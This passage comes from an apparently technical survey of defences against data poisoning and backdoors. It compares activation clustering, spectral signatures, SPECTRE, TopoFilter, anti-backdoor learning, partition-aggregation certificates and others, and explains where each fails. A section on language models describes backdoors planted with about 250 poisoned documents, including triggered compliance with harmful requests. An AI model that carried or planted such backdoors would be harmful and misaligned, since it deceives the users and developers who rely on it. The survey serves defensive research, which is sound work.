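The third step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. The simplest test compares their sizes. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while more than 99% of the poison went into a separate cluster. In a class of 950 genuine zeros and 50 marked nines, the smaller cluster would hold about 5% of the examples, which is suspicious if the defender expects an attacker to control at most, say, 10%.

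Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold set between 0.10 and 0.15. The most computationally intensive test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. If the network classifies most of the "zeros" as nines, they are probably poison.

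Activation clustering works in one case where TopoFilter fails. In the small digits example, a single poisoned point between the two groups joined them into one component. Activation clustering uses k-means, which relies on averages, so one extra point makes little difference.

K-means has more trouble when poison is rare. If a class is bell-shaped with standard deviation s along its widest direction, cutting it in half reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by about 0.64s². Separating a tight clump that makes up a share ε of the class, at distance Δ from the rest, reduces it by about ε(1 − ε)Δ². K-means favours the split with the larger reduction, so the clump must be about 3.7 standard deviations away at 5% poison and about 8 at 1%. A k-nearest-neighbour graph has no such requirement, because a clump with more than k members can form its own component however small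 its share.

Subtle triggers are also a problem for activation clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean representations don't separate well enough for the method to distinguish them.

### Measuring each class along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every example a score instead of a cluster. For each class, their method subtracts the average representation R̂ from each representation R(xᵢ) and computes the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The outlier score is

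τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The idea is that the poisoned examples share a trigger, so they all shift the same way, and this shift can become the main direction of variation. On CIFAR-10, the largest singular value for the class "bird" rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when Tran and colleagues added aeroplanes with a trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the method to federated learning, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

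The method needs no clean data, but the developer has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. It then removes 1.5 times that limit from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it deletes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the attack has only one target class, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean.

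Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poison from clean data when

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the average representations of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with smaller gaps.

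In practice, spectral signatures fail when there are few poisoned images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, planted a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 clean images. The filter removed the backdoor when there were at least 512 poisoned images. With 64 to 256, it deleted clean images and left the poison, so the retrained model was more vulnerable than one with no defence. The attack was already effective in that range, working on 63% of triggered images with 125 poisoned examples.

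Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the clean data. Suppose the genuine zeros have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and that 5% of the class is poison lying 8 units away along the narrow direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 4. The variance along the wide direction is 100, so the top singular vector points that way and the scores don't distinguish the poison from the genuine zeros.

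SPECTRE solves this by whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. The wide direction now has a variance of 1 and the narrow one about 4, so the poison stands out. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, which has to be estimated from a mixture that contains poison. An ordinary estimate would include the variance that the poison adds, and whitening would then remove it. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that after such whitening, the search for the direction of greatest variance is equally likely to choose any direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a minority of bad points.

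The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the dimension, and the representations in these experiments have 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore reduces the dimension first, but keeping too few dimensions can discard the directions that reveal the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable. It also requires the poisoned share as an input and a separate procedure to identify the target class. Its final score combines several directions, which helps when the poison is not concentrated in one. In one test with 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top whitened direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while the combined score left none.

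### Comparing examples with the statistics of their class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, objected that earlier defences expect the trigger to dominate the representation. Their detector, SCAn, treats each representation as a class average plus individual variation, and assumes that the variation has the same covariance in every class. For each class, it tests whether a mixture of two groups explains the data much better than a single group. According to the documentation of BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, SCAn finishes by fitting the mixture and making this comparison with a likelihood-ratio test.

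This lets SCAn find triggers that work on only one source class, where the representation still contains much of the source class. However, SCAn assumes that features follow a normal distribution, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that about 60% of the features they tested did not. SCAn also needs about 50 triggered images. This matters less for a complete training set than for inputs that arrive one by one, because an attack usually needs more than 50 poisoned examples. In Hayase and colleagues' experiment, the single-pixel attack stopped working when the number of poisoned examples fell to around 64.

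Ma and colleagues' own detector, Beatrix, measures how activations occur together. Suppose two groups of neurons each scan the left and right halves of an image. On a genuine zero, both groups respond on the left, so their left and right activations are (2, 0) and (2, 0). On a marked nine, one responds on the left and the other on the right, giving (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each group has the same total activation in both images, but multiplying the two groups' activations at each position and adding the products gives 4 for the zero and 0 for the nine. A Gram matrix contains these sums for every pair of groups. Beatrix also computes versions with the activations raised to higher powers, and flags inputs whose values are unusual for the predicted class.

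Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix achieves an F1 score of 91.1% for triggers that differ from image to image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. They built it to screen inputs to a finished model, and it requires a small set of clean data. Comparisons with TED in that role have given mixed results. Using Beatrix on a training set would require the same adaptation as TED, with clean reference examples from a separate source.

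### Voting among neighbours

The deep k-nearest-neighbour filter removes an example if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in representation space. It resembles TopoFilter's ζ-filter without the component rule. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes it as a defence against feature collision and a related clean-label attack. In feature collision, the filter removes the altered photograph because its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

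As in the small digits example, marked nines in a dense clump pass the vote when k is smaller than the clump. With 50 marked nines and k = 100, at least 51 of each one's neighbours come from outside the clump. These neighbours outvote the clump if they are genuine nines, but confirm the wrong label if they are genuine zeros. The component rule would remove the clump in either case, as long as no edge joined it to the zeros. A large k is also risky for small classes, since a class with 40 genuine examples can supply at most 39 of the 100 votes and a larger class nearby may outvote it.

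### What each filter needs

All the filters in the table need the labels and the activations of a trained network. The last row is the untested adaptation of TED to training data. The table leaves out persistence diagrams because an alarm from them applies to a whole batch rather than to individual examples.

| Filter | Clean examples | What the developer has to choose | Main computation besides training | Poison it can miss |
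| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation clustering | None | Largest plausible poisoned share of a class | One clustering per class | Rare poison; subtle triggers |
| Spectral signatures | None | Upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | One singular value decomposition per class | Poison in a direction where clean data vary little |
| SPECTRE | None | Poisoned share | Robust covariance estimate for the target class | Poison lost when the dimension is reduced |
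| SCAn | A small set | Significance threshold | Mixture model for each class | Triggers that differ from image to image |
| Beatrix | A small set | Alarm threshold | Gram matrices for every example | Some triggers limited to one source class |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | None | k, which should exceed the size of a clump | Neighbour search | Dense clumps close to the target class |
| TopoFilter | None for filtering | k and ζ | Neighbour search and components, repeated during training | Clumps connected to the class or larger than its clean core |
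| TED, adapted | About 20 per class | Alarm threshold | Distances to reference examples at every layer | Clean-label backdoors |

TopoFilter's practical advantages are that it does not need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned and that it filters during a single training run. The other methods train once to obtain representations and again after deleting examples. On CIFAR-10, the extra training run takes far longer than TopoFilter's neighbour searches.

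### Tests on the same poisoned data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran several of these filters on the same eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. After each filter, they retrained a network and measured its accuracy on images carrying the trigger. Higher accuracy is better, and a network with no backdoor would score about 86%. The table shows five of the eight versions. A dash means they gave no result.

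| Attack and share of data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues' filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed labels, 1.5% (experiment 1) | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Changed labels, 1.5% (experiment 3) | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Changed labels, 5% (experiment 4) | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | – | 85.2 | 83.7 |
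| Clean-label, 5% (experiment 6) | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Simpler clean-label, 10% (experiment 8) | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely helped. Spectral signatures almost removed one clean-label backdoor but did little in two of the changed-label experiments. The two successful filters, ISPL (inverse self-paced learning) and one by Khaddaj and colleagues, do not look for outliers among representations. ISPL assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues' filter measures how strongly training examples influence one another, which required training 100,000 networks for each experiment. Few developers could train that many copies of a large model.

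SPECTRE's poor result is hard to reconcile with Hayase and colleagues' claim that it removes backdoors completely, especially since Khaddaj and colleagues used the published code. Differences in the attacks or settings may explain the discrepancy.

The comparison includes no topological filter, and TopoFilter's own experiments had no attacker, so its results can't be compared with these. TED has been compared with other defences on poisoned training data with imbalanced classes and, as an input screen, with SCAn and Beatrix, but neither test shows how it would perform on these eight datasets.

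### Inconsistent testing

Conflicts like the one over SPECTRE are common. In *SoK* (November 2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, only about 5% reported running time, and nine measured how well the attack was hidden. More than 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, although the review is inconsistent about whether these papers also used harder datasets. About a fifth of the papers used ImageNet.

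On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues averaged results over several networks and attacks. After filtering with spectral signatures, the trigger still worked 41% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned. Incompatibility clustering left a simple patch attack with a success rate of 93.8% and failed to finish within ten hours in some runs. It seems to be a later version of ISPL, which was one of the best filters in Khaddaj and colleagues' test. Another filter, Meta-Sift, severely reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images but unexpectedly worked very well on ImageNet, where the trigger succeeded at most 1% of the time.

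These figures probably understate what some defences can do, because Abad and colleagues left all settings at their defaults. This particularly affects spectral signatures, which depend on a good estimate of the number of poisoned examples, though a real defender doesn't know that number. Attack success rates also varied widely for more than half of the defences when one experiment was repeated ten times, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

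The criticism also applies to topological defences, although these experiments included none. Mo and colleagues' adaptive tests of TED, for instance, used only MNIST.

### When poison and clean data do not separate

Most of these filters depend on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the type of defence can prevent this separation. If the two groups overlap, better clustering or a more robust covariance estimate helps little. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, criticise existing detectors for measuring separability by clusters or distances between representations. TopoFilter and TED also use distances, so switching to topology does not avoid the problem.

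The topological filters still make different mistakes from the others. Poison kept away from the main direction of variation, to hide it from spectral signatures, may form a separate component. If the attacker adds a few points to connect that component to the clean data, its average position may not change, so activation clustering might find it. Running both kinds of filter could therefore make an attack harder, though each would add false alarms, and poison that fully overlapped the clean data would evade both.

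### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting a backdoor is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data. They treat a trigger as another feature that a model can learn, like whiskers or a striped coat.

An attacker could paste hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. The labels would still be correct and the pictures fairly plausible. A model trained on them would tend to classify other animals as cats when they wear a hat, so the hat would work as a trigger. But a collection that no attacker had altered might also contain many cats in hats, and a model trained on it could learn the same thing. The defender could not tell from the photographs or labels which collection had been attacked.

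Some triggers, like the natural Trojans described earlier, work even if no attacker interfered with training. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on such triggers. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

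The argument does not make filtering pointless. It says that every filter must add an assumption, and that natural data which violate the assumption will cause errors. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much a model's output on examples with a feature changes when training includes one more such example:

strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

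where g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature. The attraction is that an attack which violates the assumption leaves some natural feature that would make an even better trigger. It can still fail when there is too much poison. In one experiment with 5% poisoned data, the model had already learned the trigger so well that another example changed nothing, and the AUC for finding poison by its strength was only 0.61. Training on smaller random subsets raised it to 0.99.

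Each topological method makes its own assumption, and natural data can violate all of them.

| Method | What it assumes | How clean data or models can break the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopoFilter | The correct examples of a class form one connected group, larger than any group of poison | A rare variety of the class forms its own component |
| Comparing persistence diagrams | Poison changes the shape of the data more than ordinary variation does | A new application changes the pattern of network traffic |
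| TED | A clean input keeps neighbours from its predicted class through the layers | The model mistakes an untidy 9 for a 0 |
| TED++ | A clean input also lies within a limited distance of its class | An unusual image lies far from every reference example |
| Loops among neurons | A backdoor creates unusually strong correlations between shallow and deep layers | A face classifier relies on gender |
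| TopoTrigger | The trigger consists of few separate pieces | A compact object, such as a tennis ball, changes the prediction |

If a network groups cats in hats apart from other cats, TopoFilter deletes the hat photographs whether an attacker or an honest photographer supplied them. Information from outside the dataset can help tell these cases apart. If one unknown account uploaded all the hat photographs in a single afternoon, the developer has a reason to suspect an attack that no analysis of the images could provide.

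### False alarms when poison is rare

When poison is rare, most of the examples a filter flags will be clean, even if the filter's assumption holds. In the earlier example of 50,000 training images with 1% poison and a false positive rate of 5%, raising the true positive rate from 90% to 95% increases the poisoned share of flagged images only from about 15% to 16% (475 of 2,950). If 0.1% of the data is poisoned, the improved filter flags about 2,545 images, of which about 2% are poisoned.

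For a poisoned share p, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If 0.1% of the training examples are poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. A defender can lower this rate by raising the alarm threshold, but will usually miss more poison.

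The harm done by false alarms depends on how the developer uses the flags. Deleting 5% of the clean data may be acceptable. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, deleting the 10% of training images that their filter rated most suspicious lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. However, the deleted examples may come mostly from rare groups, such as cats in hats, and accuracy on those groups may then fall by more than the average. It would also be unfair to accuse a supplier because of a flag when 98% of flags are wrong, and checking thousands of examples by hand is expensive.

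### What 250 documents mean for filters

Poisoned documents can make up far less than 0.1% of a language model's training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included between 100 and 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Larger models normally train on more text, and the largest here trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

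The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared when an existing model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

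These findings have important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more poison. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest model was also small compared with commercial systems.

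The result still makes the base-rate problem much worse. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set contains roughly 155 million documents. A filter with the same 95% and 5% rates would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 7.7 million clean ones. That is more than 32,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, and far too many to investigate individually.

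Deleting every document the filter flags could still stop the attack, because only about 12 poisoned documents would remain, well below the 100 that failed. But the attacker could plant more. If the filter misses one poisoned document in 20, planting 5,000 leaves 250. Under these assumptions, the filter doesn't rule out the attack, but it forces the attacker to plant about 20 times as many documents, and the developer loses 5% of the clean text. An attacker who adapts to the filter so that a larger share of poisoned documents passes would need to plant fewer.

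Filters also differ in how well they handle such a small share of poison. If the whole training set is treated as one class, the condition that Tran and colleagues prove for spectral signatures would require the poison to lie about 1,900σ from the clean average. A small share does not make a connected component harder to detect in the same way. In principle, 250 similar documents could form their own component among 155 million others, since k would need to be only a few dozen or less. However, any small group of unusual clean documents could also form its own component, and with so many documents there are more chances for one to connect the poison to the rest.

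None of the filters applies directly to language model pretraining, because they all compare examples within labelled classes and ordinary web text has no such labels. Most of them also require a complete training run on the suspect data before the developer can remove anything. That takes little compute on CIFAR-10, but it would roughly double the compute needed to pretrain a large language model. A developer could take representations from an existing model instead, but that model would not have learned the trigger, so the poisoned documents might not stand out.

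## Comparison with robust training and certified defences

A developer who cannot reliably find the poisoned examples can still train in a way that limits their effect. Robust training changes how a model learns from suspect data, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental. Certified defences come with a proof that a given number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction.

### Anti-backdoor learning

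*Anti-Backdoor Learning* presents a defence that exploits how easily models learn triggers. The paper tests nine attacks, each of which poisons 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the training loss (the penalty for disagreeing with the labels) fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two epochs.

A training run has 100 epochs and two stages:

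1. For the first 20 epochs, training pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. This holds back the clean examples, while the poisoned ones tend to fall through the limit. The developer then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
2. For the other 80 epochs, the model minimises the average loss on the remaining 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%. It therefore unlearns whatever the isolated examples taught it.

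If 10% of the data is poisoned, the isolated set contains at most a tenth of the poisoned examples. That can be enough because the poisoned examples share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between the two in some examples weakens it in all of them.

The table gives the 2021 results, averaged over the attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, undefended → defended (%) | Clean accuracy, undefended → defended (%) | Accuracy when nothing is poisoned, undefended → defended (%) |
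| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7 → 7.7 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 89.1 → 88.4 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.4 → 7.3 | 96.8 → 95.3 | 97.9 → 96.4 |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6 → 6.0 | 85.5 → 86.9 | 89.9 → 88.3 |

Some attacks did much better than average. The Blended attack still worked on 16% to 25% of images, and the composite attack on 30%. Because random cropping and similar image changes weaken triggers, the researchers used them with the defences but not with the undefended models, so these changes may account for part of the improvement.

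Several backdoors in one dataset pose a more serious problem. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) planted seven in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, each with its own target class, and tested six defences, including anti-backdoor learning, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Averaged over the defences, the attacks succeeded 64% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84% on GTSRB.

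They also found that networks learn some backdoors more slowly than clean data, so the examples with the lowest loss may not include that poison. Their own method, BaDLoss, compares each example's loss during training with that of 250 trusted examples, discards the 40% that differ most, and retrains. It cut the average attack success rate to 8% and 10%. However, BaDLoss is a filter, and it removes a large share of the data. The test is from 2024, so it does not show how well anti-backdoor learning works against newer attacks.

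### Decoupled training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, start from where the poison lies. In a network trained on the labels, images with a trigger form their own cluster. In a network trained without labels, they lie among images of their true class. Decoupled training therefore learns the features first and the classes afterwards:

1. Remove all labels and train the network to give similar representations to differently cropped and distorted copies of the same image. The distortions also damage the trigger, which makes it harder to learn.
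2. Freeze those features and train only the final classifier, using all the labels. Rank the examples by their loss and treat a fixed share with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Fine-tune the whole network on the credible examples with their labels and on the rest without labels.

Anti-backdoor learning treats low loss as suspicious because an ordinary network learns the trigger quickly, whereas decoupled training treats low loss as a sign that an example is clean. In decoupled training, the frozen features of a nine with the trigger still resemble those of other nines, so the label 0 is hard to fit and the loss stays high.

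Huang and colleagues report that the method, which needs no clean data, reduces the backdoor threat on several datasets and networks while keeping accuracy on ordinary images high. Clean-label backdoors could still be a problem, because a marked image of a zero, labelled 0, is easy to fit and probably keeps its label. The model then depends on features that ignore the mark, and the third stage trains those features again using the label.

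*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) instead gives the network a second branch as a decoy to absorb the backdoor. During training on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in the main branch and stayed at 100% in the decoy. When the researchers separated only the features of the two branches, the defence failed in every case because the classifier adapted to the backdoor. These are the developers' own results for a different design, but they suggest that clean features alone may not be enough.

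### Noisy and clipped gradients

A third approach limits how much any single example can influence training. Each example contributes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. In a batch of 100 examples, one poisoned example can then move the average gradient by at most C/100, and five by at most C/20. The developer also adds random noise, which hides much of the remaining influence.

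Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much each training example can affect the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. For r examples, the maximum factor is e^(rε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can make a backdoored model at most about 2.7 times as likely. For 100 examples, the limit is about 22,000 times, which offers no real protection.

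Clipping also limits the length of a gradient but not its direction, so many poisoned examples with gradients of ordinary length can still push the model in the same direction over many training steps.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* includes a related test of whether adding noise to gradients can remove a BadNets backdoor that a CIFAR-10 model has already learned. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 47.7%, and clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.6%. Those are poor results for a repair method, but they are weak evidence of how noise and clipping would perform if used from the start of training.

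### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep partition aggregation gives a firmer guarantee, and the proof is short. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proceed as follows:

1. Assign every training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that uses only the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each group.
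3. For each new input, let the k models vote and return the class with the most votes.

The assignment rule prevents an attacker who inserts an example from moving any other example into a different group. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects one group, one model and at most one vote.

Suppose the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. The most damaging thing one changed model can do is switch from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r insertions or deletions, the leader has at least n₁ − r votes and the runner-up at most n₂ + r. The prediction is safe as long as

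n₁ − r ≥ n₂ + r, or r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2

With 160 votes against 50, r can be as high as 55, which in the worst case leaves a tie at 105 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the limit is 55 if the leader comes first and 54 if the runner-up does.

These figures count added or removed examples. An altered image counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may be assigned to another group, so the same lead tolerates only 27 altered images. A changed label counts once if the assignment rule ignores labels.

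The developer can read the guarantee from the votes of models that may already be poisoned. If there are at most 55 poisoned insertions, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change it.

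### The cost of the certificate

With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each model trains on only about 200 of the 50,000 images, or 20 per class, and is much less accurate than a model trained on all of them. Using fewer models gives each one more data but lowers the largest possible lead in votes. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions on CIFAR-10 (0.018% of the training set), 20 on GTSRB and over 500 on MNIST.

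If the attacker can change only labels, a second version trains each model on all the images but only its own group's labels. At least half of the test images were safe against more than 300 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and more than 600 on MNIST. The MNIST accuracy was just over 93%, whereas ordinary networks exceed 99%.

The extra computation comes mainly after training. Each of the k models trains on 1/k of the data, so one pass through all the groups takes about as much computation as one pass by a single model over the full dataset. But the developer must store k models and run all of them on every input. The label-flip version also takes more computation to train, because every model uses all the images.

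Better voting schemes can strengthen the certificates somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this by arranging for each example to be used in several models. But the possible improvement may be limited. If a model needs 1,000 images to be accurate, 50,000 images are enough for 50 such models, and even a unanimous vote tolerates only 25 insertions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of that limit.

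Tolerating a fixed number of poisoned examples gives little protection against an attacker who can easily post more online. Tolerating the 250 documents in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues would take a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained language models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore rely on a limit on how long the attacker is active instead. They group data by the date it appeared, train a model on each recent period, and let the latest models vote. Suppose each model covers two consecutive months and the attacker is active for three. The poison can reach at most four models, however many examples the attacker posts, so a lead of nine votes is always safe. This method requires reliable dates and an attacker who does not stay active for long.

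TopoFilter's theorems assume random label flips and a large enough dataset, whereas Levine and Feizi's certificate allows the attacker to choose the worst possible examples. The certificate covers one prediction at a time and assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or the shape of the classes, but it tolerates far fewer flips. TopoFilter trained useful models with 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, while the certificate for 300 chosen flips covers changes to 0.6% of the labels.

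### Topological features inside a robust model

Topology can also be part of the training method. *When Witnesses Defend* (Arafat, Basu and colleagues, 2024) adds a topological layer to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using their features and connections. In the Cora-ML dataset, for example, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to sort the papers into seven topics. The main attacks poison the graph by adding or removing edges before training.

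The layer uses a witness complex, a faster alternative to the Vietoris–Rips filtration. The developer picks a few well-connected nodes as landmarks (5% of the nodes for Cora-ML). Every other node is a witness, which supports an edge between its two nearest landmarks and a triangle on its three nearest. Gradually loosening this rule gives a persistence diagram of the landmarks alone. For Cora-ML, the computation takes a few seconds, and the Vietoris–Rips version takes over 2,500 times as long on an ordinary processor.

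The layer computes one diagram for the whole graph and one for the neighbourhood of each landmark. It converts each diagram into a grid of numbers and combines the grids with the features the neural network learns. The method can use loops, but the experiments use only connected components.

Training also includes a penalty on the features of the diagram:

Σ (death − birth)^p · ((death + birth)/2)^q

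Arafat and colleagues argue that the penalty removes short-lived features, which are more likely to come from an attack, and keeps the long-lived ones. However, the formula seems to penalise long-lived features most. With p = 2, a feature that lasts ten times as long as another with the same average of birth and death adds a hundred times as much to the penalty.

They also prove that a small attack changes the topological features only slightly, but their bound includes a constant of about 6.6 that remains even when the attacker changes nothing, so it guarantees little about small attacks.

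The main experiments use four poisoning attacks. Nettack targets individual nodes, while mettack, PGD and Meta-PGD are designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under mettack. The first three models are standard graph networks, and the last two are existing defences.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack, without → with layer | 10% of edges changed, without layer | With layer, topology from the clean graph | With layer, topology from the poisoned graph |
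| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 82.9 → 83.8 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 71.3 |
| GAT | 84.3 → 86.1 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 81.0 → 83.6 | 70.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 → 83.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| GCN with GNNGuard | 83.2 → 84.8 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

The largest gains are in the fourth column, where the defender computed the topology before the attack. A defender who still has the clean graph could train on it instead. The last column shows the realistic case, with gains of only 0.9 to 2.7 points.

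Even those gains are not clearly gains in robustness, because the layer improves accuracy about as much when there is no attack. GCN's accuracy, for instance, falls by 12.5 points under attack with or without the layer. On Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, the layer did help GCN more under attack (5.4 points) than without one (1.6 points), but the other three models showed no clear difference of this kind.

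The layer gave better results in an adaptive test, where the attacker knew about it and changed 20% of the edges. In this test, the layer raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points on Cora-ML and 2.8 to 10.7 points on Polblogs. These figures come from a single run, and the attacker could not directly optimise against the topological features.

The paper also shows signs of copying errors. For GAT on Cora-ML, it lists identical accuracies and standard deviations for mettack and nettack, although these are different attacks. So far, there is more evidence that the layer modestly improves graph networks in general than that it defends against poisoning.

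### Choosing between filtering and robust training

Some filters, including BaDLoss and SCAn, need clean examples to run, but none of the methods in the table does. Those methods differ in what they assume about the attack and in what they do to legitimate data.

| Method | What it assumes about the poison | Effect on rare but legitimate examples | Effect when nothing is poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
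| TopoFilter | It lies outside the largest component of its class or near other labels | Deletes them if they form their own component | Still deletes stray and borderline examples |
| Anti-backdoor learning | The model learns it unusually fast | Keeps those that are hard to learn | Costs 0.7 to 1.6 points of accuracy in the 2021 tests |
| Decoupled training | Its labels conflict with features learned without labels | May remove their labels but keeps the images | Still removes labels from a fixed share |
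| Clipping and noise | There is little of it | Reduces their influence | Noise still lowers accuracy |
| Deep partition aggregation | The number of changes is below the certified limit | Most of the models never see them | Same loss of accuracy as under attack |

Robust training can reduce accuracy on legitimate examples more than filtering does. If a dataset contains 50 legitimate photographs of cats in hats, splitting it among 250 models leaves at least 200 of them without any. Anti-backdoor learning may mistake these photographs for poison because the model learns to recognise the hat quickly. Unlearning them then trains the model to give the wrong answer for cats in hats, whereas a filter that deletes them only leaves it with less information.

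A false alarm in decoupled training does little harm because the image stays in the training set. This matters when poison is rare and most flagged images are clean. Filtering, however, has an advantage when other people will use the data, because robust training protects one model but leaves the poison in the dataset.

### Using both

Several methods already combine detection with robust training. Anti-backdoor learning finds suspect examples and then uses them to make the model unlearn the backdoor, which may work better than deleting them. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 11.2% of the time after the isolated examples were deleted and the model was retrained from scratch, compared with 3.0% after unlearning. The comparison may not be exact, because the researchers isolated 20% of the data when testing alternatives to unlearning, while the unlearning figures match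 their main result, which used 1%.

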